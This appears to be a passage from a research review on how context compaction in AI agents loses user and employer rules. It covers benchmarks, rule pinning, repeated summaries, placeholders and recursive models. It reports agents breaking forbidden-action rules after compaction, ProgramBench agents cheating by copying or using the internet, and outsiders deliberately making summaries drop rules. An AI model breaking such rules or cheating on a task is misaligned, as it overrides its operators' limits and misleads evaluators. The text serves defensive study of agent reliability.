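Employers also give agents rules, such as never to email anyone outside the company. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested such rules with a benchmark called ConstraintRot. Each session starts with a rule, continues with many harmless tasks, and ends with a request that would break the rule, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. The request contains all the details the agent needs, so missing information is no reason to refuse. A program then checks whether the agent's action has the forbidden effect.

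Chen ran nine tasks three times each with seven models under seven conditions, a total of 1,323 sessions. Three of the conditions show what compaction does, with 27 sessions per model in each:

| Model | No rule given | Rule in the full history | Rule given, then compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
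| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

Chen infers from DeepSeek's result that compacting a rule can be worse than never giving one, because the summary makes the pending task look normal. That is possible, but the difference (16 versus 10 sessions out of 27) is too small to be sure.

In 405 compacted sessions with five of the models, the agents broke the rule 0% of the time when the summary contained it and 38% of the time when it did not. Some of these sessions come from a separate test, in which Chen found that outsiders can also deliberately cause the summary to omit the rule.

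Chen checked the cause by changing only the summary. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of sessions when the summary omitted it, and in none when Chen put the rule back. It also followed the rule every time with the uncompressed history. That history had only about 5,900 tokens, so it was a much weaker test of fading than ConPact's 100,000-token texts.

The summaries in the main test were very short by design. When Chen varied the length limit, the rule survived in 88% of summaries limited to 300 words and 23% of those limited to 15. Violations rose from 7% at the longer limit to 28% at the shorter one. Developers who keep summaries short to save money therefore run a higher risk of losing a rule.

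### Swapping the summarising model

GLM-5.1 could have done well because it writes good summaries or because it acts cautiously. To find out, Chen had one model write the summary and another respond to the final request. The table shows how often the acting model broke the rule, with 15 sessions for each pair:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
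| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

With GLM's summaries, all three models mostly obeyed the rule. With DeepSeek's summaries, GLM broke it in more than half of the sessions, so GLM's good record in the main test came largely from its own summaries. Chen goes further and concludes that the summarising model, not the acting one, is mainly responsible for the failure. The first row doesn't fully support that, since DeepSeek broke the rule almost three times as often as Claude after the same kind of summary.

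The swap matters for products that use a separate model for compaction, as Pi can. If that model leaves out a user's rule, a main model that follows rules reliably offers limited protection.

### Local rules and learned norms

Five of ConstraintRot's nine rules are local policies that a model has no reason to follow unless told to, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write emails only in English. The other four forbid actions that models often refuse because of their training, such as disclosing a customer's Social Security number or deleting a production database.

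Compaction raised violations of the local policies by 50 percentage points on average and violations of the other rules by 6. The largest increase was 67 points, for the English-only rule. Violations of the rules about the Social Security number and switching off audit logs did not increase. Compaction changes the model's input but not its weights, so the model keeps what it learned in training.

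This difference can make an agent look safer than it is. After a long session, an agent that had lost all of the company's own rules would probably still pass a test of whether it refuses to leak passwords. Yue's rule was also local, since clearing out old newsletters is ordinary, helpful work unless the owner of the inbox has asked the agent to wait.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

Where a rule appears in the input determines whether the software summarises it at all. Chen gave three models the same local rules in four different places and then compacted the history:

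| Where the rule was | Increase in violations |
|---|---|
| System message | 0 points |
| Message from the user | 50 points |
| Memory entry | 45 points |
| Result from a tool | 33 points |

The system message, or system prompt, was safe because the software left it out of compaction, as some agent frameworks guarantee. But the developer usually writes the system message, while a user's rules arrive in the chat. The result for memory entries also shows that saving a rule to memory doesn't protect it if the software treats the loaded entry as ordinary history. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenClaw's memory file survives compaction, so the rule the agent saved there after Yue's incident should be safer than her original message.

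Always keeping the oldest turn also prevented every violation in Chen's tests, while keeping only the most recent text led to violations in 38% of sessions. Keeping the oldest turn works when the rule is in that turn, as it was in ConstraintRot, but it wouldn't protect a rule the user adds later.

Constraint pinning preserves rules given anywhere in the conversation. The software stores each rule separately, puts the exact wording back after every compaction and checks that it is there. With pinning, none of the seven models broke a rule in the main test. The pinned text took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

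Pinning didn't make the agents refuse too many requests. Chen also gave three models permitted versions of the tasks, such as emailing a colleague or buying something below the spending limit. They completed 99% of these with the rule pinned and 90% with the rule in the ordinary history. Pinning 15 unrelated rules alongside a rule didn't weaken its effect.

The method only works for rules that the software can find and quote, so unstated expectations can't go into the store. The text in the model's window also doesn't reliably show who is entitled to change a pinned rule. When Chen tested this weakness, violations rose to 17%, and labelling the rule with its origin only reduced them to 10%. Chen concludes that rule changes need to arrive through a trusted channel outside the conversation.

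Wang and colleagues automated the first step, finding the rules. Their extractor, the small model Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message together with the assistant's previous message and the current list of rules. It adds an instruction to the list only if the instruction would clearly still apply to an unrelated question several turns later. After compaction, the software attaches the list to the summary.

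| Text | Rules in the summary | Rules in the separate list | Compliance with the summary alone | Compliance with the list added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chats | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

The extractor needs no extra training. It took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens because it skips the agent's own output and tool results. It does better than a summariser with the same goal, probably because it processes one message at a time and doesn't have to fit the rule into a few hundred tokens alongside everything else.

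The test conditions favoured the procedure, though. Most people don't begin a rule with "For the rest of this session", and the extractor loses no retention points for listing instructions meant to apply only once. The procedure also adds rules but never removes them. Yue's instruction was to wait until she gave permission, so it should lapse once she does. If it stayed on the list, the agent might keep refusing, much as models in Zhu and Yuan's tests followed outdated rules that the software kept repeating.

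Zerhoudi and colleagues' method sorts every line of an agent's stored knowledge by type before compaction. It keeps safety rules and procedures in full, shortens preferences and background facts, and can reduce records of past events to a placeholder. If the rules and procedures alone exceed the space available, the software reports the result as unsafe instead of dropping one. The method kept 96% of safety rules over five rounds. The remaining losses depend mostly on the classifier, because a rule it labels as background can disappear like any other text.

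An agent can break a rule that is still in its context, as happened in 13 of the sessions in which Wang and colleagues restated the rule. Chen's agents never broke a pinned rule in the main test, but they faced a single request soon after compaction, whereas the email agents could keep working until the window filled up again. The email agents also had a summary that might describe their job as deleting emails. For actions such as deletion, the software can ask the user for approval before it carries out the command. The inbox experiment had no such check, so the emails were safe only if the agent followed the rule.

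## 2026: What repeated summarising does to long tasks

Most of those tests compacted the history only once. An agent that works for hours may do it dozens of times, and each new summary is based only on the previous summary and the turns since then. Anything one summary leaves out will be missing from later ones unless the agent comes across it again.

Software could avoid this by storing the full history and summarising all of it again for every request, but that is slow and expensive. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with Claude Fable 5. Reading a history of 800,000 tokens costs $8, and writing a 100,000-token summary costs another $5 and takes about 26 minutes. Most summaries are far shorter, and caching can make the reading cheaper, but the software would have to repeat the process for each request. Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini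 CLI therefore build each summary on the previous one.

### Three long jobs

In October 2026, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* reported what this does to an agent's work. The team ran four models in the same coding agent, OpenCode, and varied when and how it compacted the history. The models had three kinds of job:

- In PaperBench, the agent writes the code for a published machine-learning paper from scratch. The team used three papers and allowed ten hours for each.
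- In ProgramBench, it rebuilds an existing program from a copy that it can run but not read. The team used two file managers and allowed six hours.
- In PostTrainBench, it has ten hours to improve a small language model by training it.

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have windows of about a million tokens, and GPT-5.3-Codex has 400,000. The team set compaction to start at various points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, Codex averaged 28 compactions per run, GPT-5.4 averaged 15 and Opus 4.6 averaged five. At the highest, no model averaged more than two. Gemini rarely compacted at any setting, so we can learn little from its results.

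The scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed with the compaction threshold. On PaperBench, where scores run from 0 to 1, Codex scored about 0.60 when compaction started at 260,000 tokens or later, but only 0.38 at 160,000. Its ProgramBench score stayed flat, and the PostTrainBench results varied too much to support a conclusion. The team ran each task twice per setting, so each PaperBench score is based on only about six runs.

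Codex also scored worse in runs with more than about eight compactions, while GPT-5.4 showed no decline even with 16 or more. This comparison is harder to interpret because the Codex runs with the most compactions spent most of their time repeating the same tests and rereading the same files. Compaction may have caused this looping, but the looping also filled the window and so triggered more compactions. The comparison of thresholds doesn't have this problem, because the team chose the thresholds.

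The tasks help explain why most scores held up. The goal never changes, no user adds instructions along the way, and the agent saves its work in files. If a summary omits how a function works, the agent can read the file.

The team also compared five compaction methods on PaperBench, all at the 160,000-token threshold:

| Method | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The model summarises its own history | 0.59 | 0.38 |
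| Same, with old tool results removed | about the same | about the same |
| Same, with the full history saved to a file | about the same | 0.24 |
| Same, with old reasoning removed first | 0.43 | about the same |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, writes the summary | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Opus 4.6 scored about the same with all five methods. It may have done better with Haiku's summaries because Anthropic makes both models. A developer who tested the cheaper summariser only with Opus would have missed a large drop in the other two models' scores. No method clearly beat ordinary summarising on any of the three benchmarks.

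### Rules over successive summaries

The ProgramBench prompt contains three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet and must write an original implementation. These rules appear only in the first message, so after compaction the agent sees them only if the summary restates them. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, checked every summary for each rule:

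| Summary | Rules missing, out of three |
|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 |
| 10th | 1.93 |
| 15th | 2.41 |
| 30th | 2.65 |

The summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. A person who checked 110 of the summaries mostly agreed with Sonnet's judgements. Where the two differed, Sonnet's were usually too lenient, so the true losses may be slightly higher.

The first summary loses about 31% of the rules. If each later summary lost the same share of the remaining rules, 2.92 rules would be missing after the tenth. The actual number is much lower, so a rule that gets into the first summary is less likely to be lost in a later one than it was in the first.

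Differences between models account for part of this pattern. The average Codex summary lacked 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Opus 4.6. All three were missing from 80% of Codex's summaries and from none of Opus's. Because Codex compacts most often, it probably wrote most of the thirtieth summaries. The table therefore reflects both the gradual loss of rules and a shift towards Codex, which loses the most. A single Opus run would probably lose them more slowly.

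### Whether agents break the rules they lose

In the main analysis, the team concludes that cheating began before the first compaction, so that lost rules can't explain why it starts. The detailed counts support this for only one model. They cover the runs on the two file managers in which an agent broke a rule:

| Model | Before the first summary | Later, with the rule missing from the latest summary | Later, with the rule still in it | Unclear |
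|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

Opus usually cheated within about the first 30 steps of a 1,400-step run, while the rules were still in its context. The two GPT models mostly cheated after a summary had dropped the rule. But their summaries dropped most rules nearly every time, so we would see this timing even if losing a rule had no effect on cheating.

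For a better test, the team took the runs with no violations before the first compaction and checked each rule after each summary. Agents broke a rule missing from the summary in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and a retained one in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). All 26 violations concerned the internet rule. If losing a rule made no difference, a gap this large would still occur by chance about a third of the time, so the result is compatible with a real effect but doesn't establish one.

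Chen's experiment in the previous section gives much stronger evidence that a missing rule changes behaviour, because the violations stopped when Chen put the rule back. Chen's agents were also asked to do something that would break the rule, whereas a ProgramBench agent may have no reason to use the internet between one summary and the next.

Ordinary scores can hide this problem. On the two benchmarks where the team could detect rule-breaking, it gave every run that broke a rule a score of zero. Runs without compaction then averaged 0.03 below the task's mean, while runs with 32 or more compactions averaged 0.28 below it. The unadjusted scores stayed within 0.07 of the mean. Longer runs also allow more time to cheat, though, so compaction may not be the cause.

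### Real coding sessions

Real users keep adding instructions as they work. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions between programmers and coding agents, about 69% of them with Claude Code, for *SWE-chat*. The programmers had installed a tool that publishes their sessions alongside their code, so they are early adopters rather than typical users. They corrected the agent, reported a failure or interrupted it in about half of all turns.

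The 44 sessions described earlier, in which summaries kept 81% of users' constraints, came from this collection. When a second model repeated the check, the figure was 75.5%. In both checks, the summaries dropped instructions on how to work, and on what not to do or touch, far more often than feature requests. If a summary leaves out a feature that the agent has already built, the agent can still find it in the code, but an instruction to leave a file alone exists only in the conversation.

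Many constraints never became relevant again. Among those that did, agents violated 7 of the 24 that the summary had dropped (29%) and 26 of the 137 it had kept (19%). This difference could also be due to chance.

A survival rate of 81% seems to contradict the 17% that Wang and colleagues found with ConPact, but the two tests differ in several ways:

- ConPact's average includes two methods that don't write summaries and kept almost no rules. Most of the rest used open models, while the SWE-chat summaries came from Claude Code.
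- ConPact's rules had nothing to do with the surrounding work, and two of its three kinds of history consisted of separate conversations or jobs on similar topics, joined together.
- The rule was in the first message, about 100,000 tokens before the request for a summary. Real users state constraints throughout a session, and summaries keep recent ones more often.
- More than a third of the SWE-chat constraints were feature requests, which a summary of the work would mention anyway.

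The last difference can't explain most of the gap, since even the prohibitions in SWE-chat survived 63% of the time. Artificial rules alone can't explain it either, because summaries also lost most of the real GitHub rules that Wang and colleagues tested in unbroken histories. The summarising model probably matters a great deal. In ConPact itself, GPT-5.4-mini with Pi's prompt kept most of the rules in two of the three kinds of text. Running both tests with the same summariser would settle how much it matters, but nobody has done this yet.

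### Losing track of the current step

A summary can contain the right facts and still leave it unclear what an agent should do next. Min, Wu and colleagues studied this in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), using AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. An agent in AppWorld can usually retrieve lost facts by querying the app again, so losing them should do little harm.

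The model MiniMax-M3 worked on 147 tasks and wrote its own summaries. With 4,000 to 16,000 tokens of context, dropping the oldest text worked as well as summarising or slightly better. Summarising did better only at the tightest limit, where the agent solved 72.8% of the tasks with summaries and 42.2% without them. Both methods did worse than keeping the full history. Some tasks went from being solved in both of two runs to being solved in only one.

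Min and colleagues also tested whether the agent stopped once its task was finished. With a 2,000-token limit, it stopped in 44.6% of samples when it had a summary and 77.2% when the software had dropped the oldest text, compared with 66.6% with the full history. The exact record of the last few steps evidently helped the agent stop when the task was done.

In another test, Min and colleagues restored the agent's situation at each of 590 compactions and let it continue both with and without the new summary. With the summary, the agent's first action failed more often, with about one extra failure per nine compactions. The agent also repeated more of its earlier calls over the next few steps. This resembles the loops in the DeLoop experiment, although those agents had lost the record of what they had tried, and this one could still see a summary of it. Min and colleagues can't say how much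 of the harm comes from missing information and how much from the agent using the summary badly.

Summaries can also mislead an agent by mixing plans with facts. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveyed 29 summarising prompts and found that most require decisions and next steps. An agent reading such a summary can't distinguish a plan the summariser made up from a fact that came from a tool result, and the next summary may repeat the plan, much as Gemini's notes kept it searching for a nonexistent tea. The paper proposes checking each entry of a new summary against the tool results and the previous summary, and deleting entries that contain only plans or interpretations.

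### What a summary can hold in principle

*Context Compaction Theory* examines how long a summary has to be, whatever method produces it. Tirmazi and colleagues describe compaction as a game. The history is a set X of items such as file names, error messages and instructions. The compaction method receives X and produces an output of at most B bits. A question q arrives only after that, and it has to be answered from those B bits alone.

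The game has two versions. In the selection game, the method keeps items with a total size of at most B and drops the rest, as truncation does. In the generation game, the method may write any message of up to B bits, as a summariser does.

The main theorem links the generation game to one-way communication, an established problem in computer science in which Alice knows X, Bob knows q, and Alice can send Bob a single message. According to the theorem, the smallest B that keeps the error at or below ε equals the length of the shortest message with which Bob can achieve the same error. The proof is short because the two problems are identical if the summariser is Alice and the model that reads the summary is Bob. Known limits on such messages therefore apply to every summary, however good the model is.

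For example, an agent might list the software packages a project uses, and the user might later ask whether any of them are on a list of packages with security flaws. The security list could name any package, so a summary that always leads to the right answer has to identify every package the project uses. This takes about as much space as the agent's list.

A written summary can need less space than a selection. Suppose an agent may have edited any of a project's eight files and has to record which ones it did edit. A summary can use one bit per file, or 8 bits in total. A selection that keeps the names of the edited files needs 3 bits to identify each one, so it can need up to 24. For n files, where n is a power of two, the summary needs n bits and the selection needs up to n × log₂(n).

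The theory covers only one compaction, and Tirmazi and colleagues leave repeated compaction as an open problem. The theorem also assumes that nobody chooses the question after reading the summary. It concerns only information, so there may be a short enough message that no language model could write or read.

They compared a real product with the theoretical limit by giving Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens. Anthropic's compaction service then summarised the list, with the warning that all later questions would ask whether a given address was on it. For N addresses and a summary of B bits, the lowest possible error rate in this test is about

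½ × 2^(−B/N).

The summaries were about 14,000 bits long, or roughly 1,800 characters, so even a perfect method would have been wrong about a quarter of the time. A Bloom filter, a standard way of recording a set as a pattern of bits, would have been wrong about a third of the time. Opus was wrong in 50.5% to 55.5% of its answers, no better than guessing, compared with 2% when it could see the full list. In its summaries, Opus described the list in general terms, such as phishing pages and Canadian hockey, and acknowledged that the summaries couldn't store it.

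The summaries were also very short for the task. With ten times the space, a Bloom filter's error would fall to about 0.5%. But a model would have to compute the filter itself or call a program to do it, and nobody knows whether a model could read one reliably from its context.

These limits matter for long lists, but they don't explain why summaries lose rules. ProgramBench's three rules would fit into a few dozen tokens, so the summaries had room for them, but the models left them out.

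### Placeholders for old tool results

Tool results account for about 84% of the tokens in an average turn of SWE-agent, a program for fixing software bugs. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, tested a method called observation masking, which replaces all but the last ten results with a short note that the software has omitted some lines. The agent's reasoning and actions stay in full. The alternative was a summary of the older turns, with the last ten again left unchanged. The table gives the share of 500 real bugs each model fixed and the average cost per bug:

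| Model | Full history | Placeholders | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

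Both methods roughly halved the cost in four of the five cases. Placeholders were usually the cheapest, and models using summaries did not fix clearly more bugs in any of them. When reasoning was switched on, Gemini lost accuracy with either method, but more with summaries.

Summaries also made some runs longer. Gemini without reasoning averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with placeholders. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. Placeholders help by keeping every action the agent took in its context, so the agent can use the record of what it has already tried.

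However, the right number of results to keep depends on the software. In OpenHands, another coding agent, keeping only the last ten made performance much worse, and placeholders matched summaries only after the team tuned this number. Placeholders also only slow the history's growth, so a long enough job will still fill the window. Lindenbauer and colleagues therefore combined the two methods, using placeholders first and summarising only once 53 turns had built up. In a test on 50 bugs, this cost 7% less than placeholders alone and 11% less than summaries alone.

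The experiment doesn't show how either method affects the loss of rules, because the software always kept the system prompt and the user's original request.

### Keeping the history outside the window

Software can also save the whole history in a file and let the agent search it. In the PaperBench comparison, this didn't help Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and Codex scored lower with it. These agents already had their own work on disk, so a transcript may have added little. A transcript would preserve the user's rules word for word, but the agent has to think to search it, and an agent about to delete a file may have no reason to check for a rule it has forgotten.

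Storing text outside the window works better when the agent knows what it is looking for. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) tested this with questions about very long inputs in *Recursive Language Models*. Their method stores the input as a variable in a programming environment. At first, the model sees only the input's length, a short extract and instructions for accessing the rest. It then writes code that searches the text, splits it up and sends pieces to further model calls. The results of those calls go into other variables, so they don't fill the main model's window either.

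All the systems in this table used GPT-5 to answer, and the scores are out of 100:

| Method | Questions about code (23,000 to 4.2 million tokens) | Research across 1,000 documents (6–11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated summaries | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, with the input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
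| Recursive model, one level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

In the research task, the input was far larger than GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens, and both methods that stored it outside the window scored more than 20 points higher than summarising. Part of this gap may come from the summariser, GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model used to save money.

The totals required in OOLONG depend on almost every line of a text, and those in OOLONG-Pairs depend on almost every pair of lines. The recursive model's advantage is largest on OOLONG-Pairs, but this isn't evidence against compaction, because the text is only 32,000 tokens long. That fits easily into GPT-5's window, so the summarising agent probably never had to summarise anything. GPT-5 failed even with all the text in view, while the recursive model succeeded by using a program to go through the pairs.

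Extra levels of recursive calls can help or hurt. With three levels instead of one, GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs rose from 58 to 76, while Qwen3-Coder's fell slightly, from 23.1 to 21.1. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker model's decline to mistakes in its code, which spread when each call can start more calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and found that deeper recursion led to redundant calls, badly formatted answers, long delays and a steep rise in token use.
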